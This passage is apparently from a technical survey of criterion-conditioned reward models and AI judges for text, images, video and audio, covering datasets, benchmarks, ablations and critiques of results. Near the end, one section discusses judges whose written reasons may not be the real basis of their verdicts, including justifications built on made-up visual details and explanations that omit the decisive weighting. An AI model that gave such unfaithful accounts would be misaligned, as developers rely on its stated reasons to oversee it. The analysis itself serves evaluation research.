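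With reversed pairs, a judge cannot do well by ignoring the criterion. The same two responses appear under two opposing criteria, so such a judge gives them the same score difference $d$ both times, and its total loss is $-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$. This is lowest at $d = 0$, where the loss per example is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the same as guessing.

### Training on reversed preferences

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a text dataset of such reversals, called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). They took about 42,000 open-ended prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two responses, so that each criterion favoured a different response. They instructed it to choose unrelated criteria, not opposites such as brevity and detail. Automatic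 checks then removed poor examples.

In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion is the use of verified nutritional and historical facts, and the second is coverage of the economic impact on the food industry. One response mentions vitamin C and the dish's Canadian origin in the 1960s, while the other discusses sales. A second version of the dataset replaces each criterion with a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition, and the judge must infer what that person needs.

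The dataset has 10,167 paired samples for training and 1,000 for testing. In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The team then fine-tuned Mistral RM, a 7-billion-parameter scalar judge, on about 34,000 examples from RPR and UltraFeedback to produce what they called a context-aware reward model (CARM).

| Judge | RPR, no criterion | RPR, with criterion | RPR, with scenario | Multifaceted Bench, with system message |
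|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| CARM | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Without a criterion, every judge scores about 50% because the pairs are evenly reversed. The 98.5% probably overstates how well CARM would serve real users, because the same model wrote the training and test examples in the same format. The team also deliberately made the examples easy so that the labels would be reliable. Training added 11 points on Multifaceted Bench, which is a better guide to the training's effect on unfamiliar preferences because different researchers built that benchmark.

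CARM's accuracy dropped to 80.3% when the same user profile applied to all the test prompts. Some of that drop may come from unreliable labels, since GPT-4 Turbo supplied the profile labels but reproduced only 73.8% of them when it scored responses one at a time.

A harsher test used choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. With no criterion, CARM agreed with people's choices 77.2% of the time. Pitis and colleagues then instructed the judges to rate poor responses higher. A judge that fully complied would reverse its verdicts and agree with people about 23% of the time. CARM still agreed 51.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for Mistral RM and 39.3% for GPT-4 Turbo. CARM could hardly have learned to do better from RPR, whose instructions required both responses in every pair to be of high quality. A judge can therefore learn to apply a criterion when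 choosing between two good answers and still not fully follow one that conflicts with general quality.

The paper also gives a formal argument for stating the criterion. Let $\Delta$ be how much more one response is really worth to the user than the other, and let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the judge's estimate of that difference under criterion $c$. If $c$ is the user's real criterion and $\hat c$ the one the system assumes, then

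$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the judge's error when it has the right criterion, and the second is the effect of assuming the wrong one. Suppose the coin analogy is worth 2 points more than the alternative to a newcomer, and the judge, given the newcomer's criterion, estimates 1.5. The first term is 0.5. If the system instead assumes a researcher, for whom the judge rates the coin analogy 1.5 points below the alternative, the second term is 3, the difference between 1.5 and −1.5. A user who states the criterion accurately removes the second term, and training the judge on criteria can reduce the first.

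### System messages and principles

A system message is an instruction that a developer or user places before a conversation, and a natural place to state a lasting preference. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, collected about 66,000 user instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages for each. Every message combines preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For a question about comparing two strings in Python, one message describes readers who know basic programming and asks for several solutions. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a response to suit each of the 197,000 messages.

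To make a preference pair, the team chose a message, labelled the response written for it as preferred, and used a response written for another message as the rejected one. Labelling takes almost no work because nobody has to compare the two responses. But a label may be wrong, since a response written for a different message may satisfy this one just as well. The same model wrote both responses, so general quality gives few clues about which one is labelled preferred, and this helps teach the judge to read the message.

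The main results concern a chatbot called Janus, which the team trained on the same data. On 921 prompts with new system messages, human evaluators rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's 66.4% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 72.4% of the time. This is good evidence that a model trained on many stated preferences can follow new ones, but only indirect evidence about judges. These prompts make up Multifaceted Bench, on which CARM scored 78.7%, the highest of the judges that Pitis and colleagues tested.

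Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, use the word "principle" for a criterion that can apply to many prompts, such as a preference for concise language without jargon. They wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. Their judge reads a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, then writes its reasoning, scores each response and ranks them all. Judging ten responses this way takes one pass, while comparing every pair would take 45.

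The judge was trained by reinforcement learning, with 85% of the reward for accuracy and 15% for a complete and consistent format. Larger mistakes reduce the accuracy reward more. If three responses deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers the reward more than swapping the last two. Ordinary preference pairs don't record how much better one response is than the other.

To test judges on new principles, Yu and colleagues built RABench from 50 of the 200 principles. Ten language models answered each prompt under instructions to follow the principle, and four AI judges scored and ranked the answers. An algorithm kept the longest ordering that enough of the judges supported, for example three of the four. Two people then checked every ranking, and the team kept the 1,002 that both accepted, which are equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

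The team reports that existing judges generalise poorly on this test, but the test doesn't fully isolate the ability to follow a principle. All the responses in a ranking attempt to follow the same principle, and stronger models probably follow it better, so a judge could rank some responses correctly just by recognising good writing. Ranking the same responses under several opposing principles would rule this out.

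*RLBFF* (2025) uses feedback people wrote about individual responses. A language model extracts yes-or-no principles from this feedback, such as whether code is readable, and the judge learns to predict whether a response satisfies a given principle. Because each label applies to a single response, the judge can learn that both responses meet a requirement or that neither does.

### How Omni-RewardModel-BT was built

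Omni-RewardModel-BT extends the conditional loss beyond text. "BT" stands for Bradley-Terry and distinguishes this scalar judge from a related model that writes out its reasoning. Jin and colleagues built the BT model in four steps.

1. **Collect general pairs.** They took about 248,000 pairs from existing datasets, with no criterion attached.
2. **Write criteria.** They sampled pairs from existing datasets and asked GPT-4o for a criterion that favoured one of the two responses, with the matching label. GPT-4o could favour either response, so a criterion could reverse the original label. Unlike in RPR, the procedure did not require an opposing criterion for every pair.
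3. **Check the criteria.** GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Gemma 3 12B checked that each label followed from its criterion. About 69,000 pairs make up the final set. A filter of this kind catches careless errors, but it may also discard correct labels that the smaller models can't verify, such as those that depend on a fine visual detail.
4. **Train the judge.** They started from MiniCPM-o-2.6, which accepts text, images, video and audio. They froze its vision and audio encoders and trained the language model and a new output layer that produces the score. The criterion enters as a system message, and general pairs have none.

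| Task | General pairs | Pairs with a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 50,000 | 24,277 |
| Text and image to text | 133,124 | 28,178 |
| Text to image | 52,944 | 17,064 |
| Text to video | 11,795 | 0 |
| Text and video to text | 0 | 0 |
| Text and audio to text | 0 | 0 |
| Text to audio | 0 | 0 |
| Text to 3D | 0 | 0 |
| Image editing | 0 | 0 |

The dataset is therefore also short of preference data outside text and images, the shortage it was meant to help correct. Half of the pairs concern text answers about images, and fewer than 4% concern video. The judge never trains on a preference about sound, a 3D object or an edited image, or on a criterion for a video. Any ability it has on those tasks must come from the base model or transfer from other tasks.

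Without ties, the finished judge averages 73.68% over the nine tasks of Omni-RewardBench, slightly above GPT-4o's 73.13%. Its lead comes from the two audio tasks. On the other seven, it averages 74.5%, about two points behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is still a strong result for a judge that started from a small open model.

Jin and colleagues describe the improvement over the base model as 20%. The difference is 18.7 points when ties count and 11.5 when they don't. The smaller figure is safer to rely on because the scalar judge has an advantage in tie scoring.

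### What the criterion data adds

Jin and colleagues trained additional versions of the judge on parts of the dataset to measure how much each kind of data contributed. The table gives each version's accuracy without ties.

| Task | Base model | Text pairs only | Image-question pairs only | Generated images and video only | General pairs only | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 74.0% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 59.8% | 62.3% | 85.8% |
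| Text and image to text | 66.1% | 67.2% | 73.7% | 55.4% | 61.4% | 72.8% |
| Text and video to text | 71.6% | 76.8% | 77.9% | 59.7% | 74.2% | 79.5% |
| Text and audio to text | 69.8% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 63.5% | 59.3% | 75.5% |
| Text to image | 58.5% | 51.5% | 47.6% | 67.8% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| Text to video | 61.2% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 68.9% | 72.8% |
| Text to audio | 54.8% | 58.1% | 63.6% | 58.8% | 66.2% | 66.4% |
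| Text to 3D | 54.9% | 56.1% | 58.0% | 77.3% | 73.9% | 77.7% |
| Image editing | 48.8% | 59.9% | 61.4% | 65.7% | 58.9% | 65.7% |

The last two columns differ only in whether training included the 69,000 pairs with criteria. Leaving them out lowers accuracy by 23 points on plain text, 16 on text answers about audio and 11 on text answers about images. With ties, accuracy on plain text falls from 75.30% to 54.92%, below the untrained base model's 61.39%. On this evidence, training on 248,000 general pairs made the judge worse at following a written criterion. General training may have taught it a fixed standard that overrode the criterion.

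The comparison with the base model is not quite fair, because the base model reads both responses together and writes a critique before choosing, while the trained versions score each response alone with a new output layer. This change of format may explain some of the drop below the base model, but it can't explain the 23-point gap between the last two columns, since both of those judges are scalar.

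That gap could partly reflect the amount of data, since adding the criterion data raises the number of text pairs from 50,000 to about 74,000. A clean control would add the same pairs without their criteria. Still, the text-only version's results suggest that quantity is not the main cause. Its text data appears to include the pairs with criteria, and it scored 85.3% on text, against 62.3% for the general-only version, despite training on far fewer pairs in total.

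Training on image questions gave a similar result. A judge trained only on text answers about images reached 85.8% on plain text, the same as the judge trained on all the data. Matching a written answer to a written criterion seems to be largely the same skill whether or not the question includes a picture.

For generated images, the criterion data made almost no difference, although it included 17,064 image pairs. Accuracy was 68.0% without it and 67.1% with it. One possible reason is that the benchmark's image criteria often favor the image that is better overall. For a prompt requesting a "hyper detailed" portrait of a witch, the annotators' criteria are a balanced composition, a witch who stands out from the background and plenty of intricate detail. A better picture could easily win on all three, so a judge with a fixed standard would do well. Alternatively, the judge may interpret the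 criterion correctly but fail to detect the feature it describes. Measuring accuracy only on image pairs whose winner changes with the criterion would help separate the two explanations.

The paper concludes that this kind of training effectively alleviates preference rigidity. The ablation supports that conclusion for written answers but not for generated images or sound, and the gains for generated video and 3D objects are under 4 points.

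The text result may also be higher because the training data and the benchmark share sources. Omni-RewardBench draws some of its text prompts from RPR, which took its prompts from UltraFeedback, and Jin and colleagues also built 7,901 of their training pairs from UltraFeedback. The training data and the benchmark also share VLFeedback for image questions and Human Preference Dataset v2 for generated images. Unless the team removed duplicates, the training data may include some of the test prompts. The criteria would still be new to the judge, since the annotators wrote those separately.

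### Transfer to media without training data

Training on text alone raises the judge's text-to-audio accuracy only from 54.80% to 58.08% when ties are excluded. Counting ties makes the transfer look much larger, with a rise from 21.90% to 55.96%, although the judge has never trained on a preference about sound.

Most of the larger gain probably arises because the base model often answers "tie". The base model picks the right clip in 217 of the 396 items that have a winner, and the text-trained judge does so in 230. If the base model had kept its 217 correct answers and never declared a tie, it would have scored 52.8% on the 411 items. So about 31 of the 34 points come from how ties are scored. The remaining gain is 13 items, which could be due to chance.

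Training on all the data has a more convincing effect, raising the count from 217 to 263, or 66.41% when ties are excluded. Some criteria share clips, but even if each pair of clips counted only once, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way, so the judge is very likely doing better than chance.

The judge must also be using the sound, since the text is the same for both clips in a pair. But it may be responding to something as simple as loudness, and all the clips come from one generator. The general-only version does just as well, at 66.16%, so this improvement doesn't come from learning to follow criteria.

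A higher score on text answers about audio is weaker evidence that the judge uses the audio. In one benchmark item, the criterion is whether a description of some music uses technical musical vocabulary, which a judge can decide without the audio. Training on text alone raised accuracy on text answers about audio from 69.8% to 74.6%, which fits the judge having become better at comparing written answers.

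Transfer to 3D objects is much larger and easier to explain. Training on generated images and video alone raises 3D accuracy from 54.9% to 77.3%, almost as much as training on everything does. The judge receives each 3D object as a set of pictures, so the skills it learned from images apply directly. The same training raises accuracy on edited images from 48.8% to 65.7%.

Training on one kind of task can also lower accuracy on others. The text-only judge drops to chance accuracy on generated images and video, and the version trained only on generated images and video loses 14 points on text. A developer who wants one judge for several media therefore needs preference data from both groups of tasks. For sound, the best version still picks the wrong clip a third of the time, so transfer from other tasks does not replace training on audio comparisons.

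### Do these criteria resemble what users ask for?

The criteria in Omni-RewardData, like those in Omni-RewardBench, were written after the responses, whereas users normally say what they want first. GPT-4o also chose the winning response as it wrote each criterion. The four datasets with a known procedure differ in both respects.

| Dataset | When the criterion was written | Who or what decided the winner |
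|---|---|---|
| RPR | Before the responses | GPT-4 Turbo wrote each response to win under one criterion |
| Lee and colleagues' pairs | Before the responses | The response written for the chosen message wins by assumption |
| RABench | Before the responses | Four AI judges, with a check by two people |
| Omni-RewardData | After the responses | GPT-4o, with a check by three models |

In an experiment by Pitis and colleagues, adding a written context helped CARM much more when the context was written after the user's choice was known. They took 1,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and had GPT-4 write a likely context for each, such as what the user cared about. When GPT-4 was given only the prompt and both responses, adding its context raised CARM's agreement with the user's choice from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, agreement rose to 90.9%.

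That jump may have occurred because knowing the choice helped GPT-4 identify what the user wanted, or because GPT-4 simply described the winning response. If someone chose an answer that contained a table, GPT-4 could write that the user values tables, even if the user chose it for its clearer explanation. Pitis and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which the context names the preferred response and leaves the judge nothing to decide. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, but it shows that high accuracy with criteria written after the choice doesn't imply high accuracy with preferences stated beforehand.

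A criterion written in hindsight to separate two responses always points to a difference between them, but in use, two responses may meet a criterion equally well. Suppose a user asks for a video in which a dog looks happy, and the dog wags its tail in both clips. The clips should get about the same score on that criterion. Bradley-Terry training on pairs that always have a winner gives the judge no examples of such ties, so the judge may favour one clip for its lighting. A generator trained on those scores would then learn to produce that lighting, even though the criterion was about happiness.

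Writing criteria after seeing the responses has practical advantages. If people wrote them in advance, many pairs would tie or depend on something neither response addressed, and the annotation budget would produce fewer useful labels. A criterion that clearly separates two responses is also a good way to teach a judge that criteria matter. Hindsight criteria are therefore reasonable for training, but they are a poor basis for estimating how well a judge will serve users.

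In a fairer test, each person would write a prompt and a stated preference together, then choose between responses generated afterwards or call a tie. The test should also keep vague preferences, unlike Omni-RewardBench. Multifaceted Bench comes closest to this order, since its system messages came before the responses that the judges compared. CARM's accuracy was 20 points lower on Multifaceted Bench than on RPR. Less reliable labels may explain some of that gap, but a developer would be wise to expect accuracy closer to the lower figure on real requests.

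## Judges that write out criteria before deciding

A scalar judge outputs only a score, so a developer can't tell whether the score reflects the user's criterion or just how polished the response is. Generative judges write out their reasons before deciding. Some use a criterion the user supplies, while others first write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the case, sometimes with weights.

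Most preference data contain a label for the winner but no explanation for the judge to imitate. Developers therefore either reward the judge when its verdict matches the label or have a stronger model write explanations for the judge to imitate. Some do both.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

The usual algorithm for rewarding verdicts is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each pair of responses, the judge writes several assessments, each ending in a verdict, and each assessment earns a reward $r_i$. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

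$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes assessments with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from the starting model.

Suppose a judge trained with GRPO writes six assessments of one pair, and four name the right winner. If the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so $A_i$ is +0.71 for each right assessment and −1.41 for each wrong one. If all six are right or all six are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

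Every word of an assessment has the same $A_i$, so a correct verdict also reinforces any bad argument that led to it. This can happen often with only two possible answers, because a judge that guesses is right half the time.

Jin and colleagues used GRPO to train Omni-RewardModel-R1, the generative counterpart of their scalar judge, Omni-RewardModel-BT. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts text, images and video, and froze its vision encoder. They trained it on 10,000 samples, about 3% of the data used for the scalar judge, and the generative judge generated six assessments per pair. They did not train it to imitate explanations from a larger model. The table gives accuracy without ties on the seven tasks that don't involve audio.

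| Task | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Omni-RewardModel-R1 | Omni-RewardModel-BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 80.9% | 81.8% | 85.8% |
| Text and image to text | 66.3% | 69.5% | 72.8% |
| Text and video to text | 79.0% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Text to image | 65.5% | 71.2% | 67.1% |
| Text to video | 64.6% | 62.0% | 72.8% |
| Text to 3D | 64.8% | 72.4% | 77.7% |
| Image editing | 50.7% | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average | 67.4% | 69.7% | 74.5% |

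With ties included, training raised the average from 55.77% to 60.18%, about twice the gain in the table. Part of that larger gain probably comes from how the judge handles ties, because accuracy on generated video rose by 10 points with ties but fell by 2.6 points without them.

The judge improved most on generated images, edited images and 3D objects, which it receives as pictures. The declines on the two video tasks were about a dozen items each and could be due to chance. If the 10,000 samples had the same mix as the full dataset, only about 370 of them involved generated video.

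The scalar judge is ahead by almost 5 points, but it had over thirty times as much training data and a different base model, so this comparison doesn't show that writing reasons lowers accuracy. Jin and colleagues report that the generative judge surpasses existing specialised judges, but it leads the best of them, UnifiedReward 1.5, by only half a point with ties and less than a point without. They fairly describe their reinforcement learning as a preliminary exploration.

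### Whether writing reasons first improves accuracy

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Jin and colleagues had general-purpose models judge the benchmark both with and without writing a critique before the verdict. Writing a critique improved the weaker judges but did little for the stronger ones and sometimes made them slightly worse.

They suggest that strong models already do enough reasoning internally. Another possible explanation is that the strong models' remaining errors come from misperceiving a picture or video, which a written argument cannot correct. If the first explanation is right, a developer can skip the critique and save computation, but if the second is right, the judge needs better input.

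The finding doesn't extend to every kind of judging. In Pan and colleagues' experiments on conflicting criteria, reasoning almost eliminated violations of an explicit rule. Written steps are more useful to a judge that has to apply several conditions in order than to one that has to decide which of two portraits is more symmetrical. The finding also covers only models prompted to reason, not judges trained to do so.

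### Omni-RRM and five fixed criteria

Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-RRM*, trained a judge to explain its verdicts on text answers about images, video and audio. They used no human preference labels in training.

1. **Generate pairs.** A stronger and a weaker model answered the same question about an image, video or sound clip. For video, for example, these were the 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The team did not assume that the stronger model's answer was better.
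2. **Label them.** Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored both answers, chose a winner and justified the choice on five criteria: fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. The team discarded pairs on which the two models disagreed. The resulting dataset, Omni-Preference, has about 17,000 image pairs, 12,200 video pairs and 11,800 audio pairs.
3. **Copy the explanations.** The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni to write the five justifications and a verdict in a fixed format.
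4. **Apply GRPO.** The reward was a weighted sum,

$$r = w_{\text{fmt}}R_{\text{fmt}} + w_{\text{pref}}R_{\text{pref}} + w_{\text{rub}}R_{\text{rub}}$$

where $R_{\text{fmt}}$ checks the format, $R_{\text{pref}}$ checks the verdict, and $R_{\text{rub}}$ uses fixed rules to check that the justifications cover all five criteria, compare the two answers and support the verdict.

The team also trained a version, Omni-RM, with the same two stages but no written justifications. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter models.

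| Judge | VL-RewardBench (images) | Multimodal RewardBench (images) | ShareGPT-Video | Audio-HH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 57.8% | 57.5% | 66.3% | 62.4% | 61.0% |
| Omni-RM, no justifications | 64.0% | 60.6% | 68.7% | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| Omni-RRM before GRPO | 60.4% | 61.0% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| Omni-RRM | 67.1% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 66.8% | 71.8% |

Accuracy is 10.8 points higher than the base model's, a relative gain of 17.7%. The abstract incorrectly describes the 17.7% as an absolute gain.

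Justifications account for 7.4 of those points, which is good evidence that they helped, though it is less clear how. Omni-RM was trained without the explanations from GPT-4o-mini and Doubao, so it had less information to learn from and could not reason before deciding. Training a judge to give its verdict first and its justifications afterwards would separate the two effects. The 3-billion-parameter judge gained 6.1 points from justifications, slightly less than the larger one, so the pattern that Jin and colleagues found for prompting does not reappear here. Both judges are small, however, so the comparison covers a narrow range of sizes.

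Justifications added only 2.5 points on audio. Kong and colleagues built the audio test by converting text prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to synthetic speech, and they kept the original human labels. A judge that recognises the words can treat this as a text task, so the score is weak evidence of how well the judge handles music, background noise or tone of voice. They acknowledge that the test lacks real recording noise and variation between speakers.

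Another experiment tested whether judges benefit from training on several media. The 3-billion-parameter judge scored 65.1% on audio after training on all three media and 63.8% after training on audio alone. Leaving out the video data lowered its score on video by only 0.4 points but its score on images by 2.8. These results suggest that the training mostly taught the judge how to compare written answers in general, although removing a medium also reduced the amount of training data.

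Omni-RRM is more transparent because it shows its criteria, but users can't change them, so it remains as rigid as before. Discarding every pair on which the two labelling models disagreed also removed many of the cases where a reasonable person could choose either answer.

### Criteria that change with the prompt

A fixed list of criteria omits whatever its designers didn't expect. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with UnifiedReward-Flex, which judges generated images and video using some criteria it writes for each case.

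For images, the judge always starts from three broad dimensions: match to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics. It then fills each one with criteria that suit the prompt and the two outputs. It can also add a dimension, such as "Action Dynamics & Physics" for a video with a lot of movement and physical contact. It picks a winner on each dimension and combines these results to pick an overall winner.

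The team first trained UnifiedReward-Flex to copy structured assessments from a stronger proprietary model. In the second stage, they applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to pairs of assessments. For each pair of images or videos, the judge wrote two assessments, and the team built a training pair as follows:

- If only one assessment reached the human-labelled verdict, they preferred that one.
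- If both did, a proprietary model chose the one whose criteria were more flexible and better grounded in the case, and people checked the choice.
- If neither did, they discarded the pair.

Discarding those pairs means the judge learns nothing from cases it always gets wrong, as in GRPO. The preference for flexible assessments could also teach it to add dimensions that look thoughtful but don't affect which output people like. Wang and colleagues report that the judge consistently outperforms strong baselines on images and video.

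In the paper's title, "personalized" means adapted to the prompt and the content, not to the user. Two people who request the same video get the same treatment, even if one cares about realistic motion and the other about mood. The judge also sets the weight of each dimension, so its own preferences can determine the result when the dimensions favour different outputs.

### Rubrics learned from contrasting responses

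UnifiedReward-Flex writes its criteria after receiving both outputs, so it could choose criteria that favour the output it already prefers. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by splitting the work between two text models. A rubric generator receives only the prompt, and a judge then compares the responses using the rubric.

To create training data for the generator, the team used a method they call contrastive rubric generation. A language model receives a prompt, several responses, and labels showing which responses people or other models preferred, then writes criteria that explain those preferences. The criteria are either hard rules stated in the prompt, such as a word limit, or principles, which are general qualities such as sound reasoning.

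The same language model then uses the rubric to judge the responses. The team kept a rubric only if it led to the right verdict on at least half of the prompt's pairs, and used only the pairs judged correctly. This removes rubrics that favor the wrong response, but an irrelevant rubric still passes if the model would have chosen correctly without it. Running the same check with no rubric would show how often this happens.

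Both models learn by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The table shows results on four of the ten tests and the average of all ten.

| Judge | FollowBench | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | RM-Bench chat | HelpSteer3 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, writing its own rubric | 71.3% | 8.1% | 63.9% | 60.8% | 57.7% |
| RM-R1-7B | 56.3% | 20.6% | 64.2% | 65.2% | 61.7% |
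| Rubric-RM-8B | 76.1% | 34.4% | 65.7% | 67.0% | 70.1% |

Rubric-RM, the trained judge, scores 8.4 points higher than RM-R1-7B, the best earlier judge of similar size. Nearly four fifths of that lead comes from the five tests of whether a response follows explicit instructions. On HelpSteer3, which tests general preferences, the lead is under 2 points. This difference makes sense because a generator can copy a word limit from the prompt, but has to infer why one of two acceptable answers is more appealing. Rubric-RM also has a newer base model, which may explain part of the lead.

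The same pattern appears with larger models. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote a rubric and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged with it, the average was 71.3%, compared with 64.9% for judging directly. About 70% of this gain came from two parts of RewardBench 2. On the easier chat questions of the original RewardBench, the rubric lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%, which suggests that a rubric can make a judge miss differences it would otherwise catch.

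Later work reuses the contrastive approach. *CDRRM* (2026) describes training a rubric generator on rubrics that a much larger model wrote for just 3,000 instructions from the OpenRubrics data. In *QUBRIC* (2026), the rubric writer compares a stronger model's response with a weaker one from the model in training. Its instructions, which the paper includes, require each criterion to test one thing and to contain all the facts needed to check it, so a judge with weak subject knowledge can still apply it.

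Under one of these instructions, the writer treats content that appears in both responses as probably essential and makes it a critical criterion. This is risky because if both responses make the same mistake, that mistake can become a requirement, and a policy trained with the rubric would lose points for correcting it.

### Several roles instead of one rubric writer

A rubric from a single model reflects one view of what matters. Fu and colleagues have one model write criteria in five roles, and they tested whether the improvement comes from the roles or just from having more criteria.

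Each role writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A response's score is the share of the total weight that it earns:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. As a control, the team ran a generic rubric writer five times and combined the results in the same way. The table gives accuracy with the small model Qwen2.5-3B, where the generic writer also saw a sample response.

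| Rubric | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Generic writer, once | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| Best single role (educator) | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| Generic writer, five times | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Five roles combined | 51.2% | 55.1% |

Repetition accounts for about a third of the improvement, and the roles account for the rest. On RewardBench 2, even the best single role did worse than the generic writer, so the benefit comes from combining roles. The ablation covers only one small model, but the full method beat the generic writer on all five models tested.

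Combining lists also changes the weights. Fu and colleagues remove only criteria with identical wording, because they treat agreement between roles as a sign of importance. Their example rubric for the impossible request to analyse every NASDAQ company has two differently worded criteria that reward admitting the problem, which together account for 6 of the 25 points. That emphasis is reasonable here, but a model that tends to repeat a minor concern in every role would give it too much weight.

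The method only partly addresses the complaint about a single voice. One model plays all five roles, so the "user" is the model's guess about a typical user. The paper also acknowledges that a fixed set of roles will suit some questions poorly.

### Criteria from the user and criteria from the judge

The systems differ in who or what chooses the criteria, which determines whether they can adapt to an individual.

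| System | Source of the criteria | Criteria depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-RewardModel-R1 | User | The user's stated preference |
| Omni-RRM | Researchers | Nothing, as the five are fixed |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | Judge, plus three fixed dimensions | Prompt and both outputs |
| OpenRubrics | Rubric generator | Prompt |
| Multi-role rubrics | One model in five roles | Prompt and a sample response |

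Only the first system can give two people different rankings of the same responses to the same prompt. In the superposition example, a generated rubric might require formal definitions, an analogy, or both, but the researcher and the newcomer would still get the same ranking.

Generated criteria are still useful when the user's wish is vague. If someone wants a dog to look playful, a judge can turn that into checks such as a wagging tail or a happy face. Showing these checks to the user before judging would make it easy to catch a wrong guess about what they meant.

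The judge may also apply goals that aren't in the criterion. In an example from Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o judged edits that replaced coffee with beer. The criterion was whether the beer was clearly recognisable by features such as foam and colour. GPT-4o found both features in each edit, but rejected the annotators' choice because it showed several glasses and had changed the cake. Preserving the rest of the picture is a sensible goal, but the criterion didn't include it.

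### Whether the written reasons explain the verdict

In the beer example, readers can see the error in the judge's written reasons. A scalar judge with the same fault would only have returned the wrong ranking. But written reasons can be readable and persuasive without being the actual basis of the verdict, and the usual training methods do little to make the two match.

Training rewards Omni-RewardModel-R1 for its verdict, whether or not its stated reasons are true. The rules for Omni-RRM check that the justifications support the verdict, but not that they describe the recording correctly. A judge could base its verdict on a text shortcut, justify it with a made-up visual detail, and still pass both checks.

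Some training explanations are also written to fit a known answer. *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* describes how the SG-PVR team prepared examples for its video judge. When a larger model assessed how well a video matched its prompt and reached the wrong score, the team gave the model the correct score and had it write a new assessment. For video quality, the team used GPT-4o mini to lightly reword explanations to match the target score, a practice taken from the earlier judge VideoScore2. The judge is then trained on these texts as if the reasons in them had led to the score.

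The team rejected explanations whose evidence didn't support the conclusion. For video quality, they also hid the score and checked whether a model could infer it from the explanation alone. These checks make the explanations coherent, but the explanations can still be false or unrelated to how the judge decides.

In Pan and colleagues' tests of conflicting criteria, a recent reasoning model often failed to state the weighting its verdict relied on. This is the most direct evidence of a mismatch, and it shows that explanations can omit a decisive step, at least for text. For images and sound, a developer could remove the picture or recording and check whether the judge still describes details from it. A developer could also replace the written reasons with reasons for the opposite choice before the judge gives its verdict. If the verdict never changes, the judge probably isn't using the written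 reasons.

### Errors in rubrics for video and sound

Free-form assessments of video often skip part of the prompt. According to *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding*, earlier reasoning judges have no explicit list of what to verify and do not state the visual evidence for their conclusions. The paper's model, SG-PVR, therefore breaks the prompt into single claims, marks each one as critical or minor, and labels each one supported, partially supported or contradicted.

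It also converts the video into a written record of objects and events with start and end times. An entry might record that a dog chases a ball from second 2 to second 4. The judge checks each claim against both the record and the video, so a developer can see which event it missed or put in the wrong order.

A complete list of criteria doesn't guarantee correct checks. The same model writes the record and the verdict, so an event it misreads can cause errors in both. The approach also has no clear advantage in predicting ordinary human ratings of how well a video matches its prompt. SG-PVR matched the human score exactly 39.8% of the time on one benchmark, while VideoScore2 did so 46.0% of the time with an extra stage of reinforcement learning and 39.0% without it.

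There is much less evidence on rubrics for generated sound. Omni-RewardModel-R1 takes no audio, UnifiedReward-Flex covers images and video, and OpenRubrics and the multi-role method cover only text. Omni-RRM accepts audio but judges text answers, and none of its five criteria directly concerns how a clip sounds. The closest evidence comes from Liang and colleagues' study of generated video with sound. Their judge had the right criterion, with written instructions for assessing synchronisation, but couldn't apply it reliably and rated the timing of Sora 2's videos much higher than people did.

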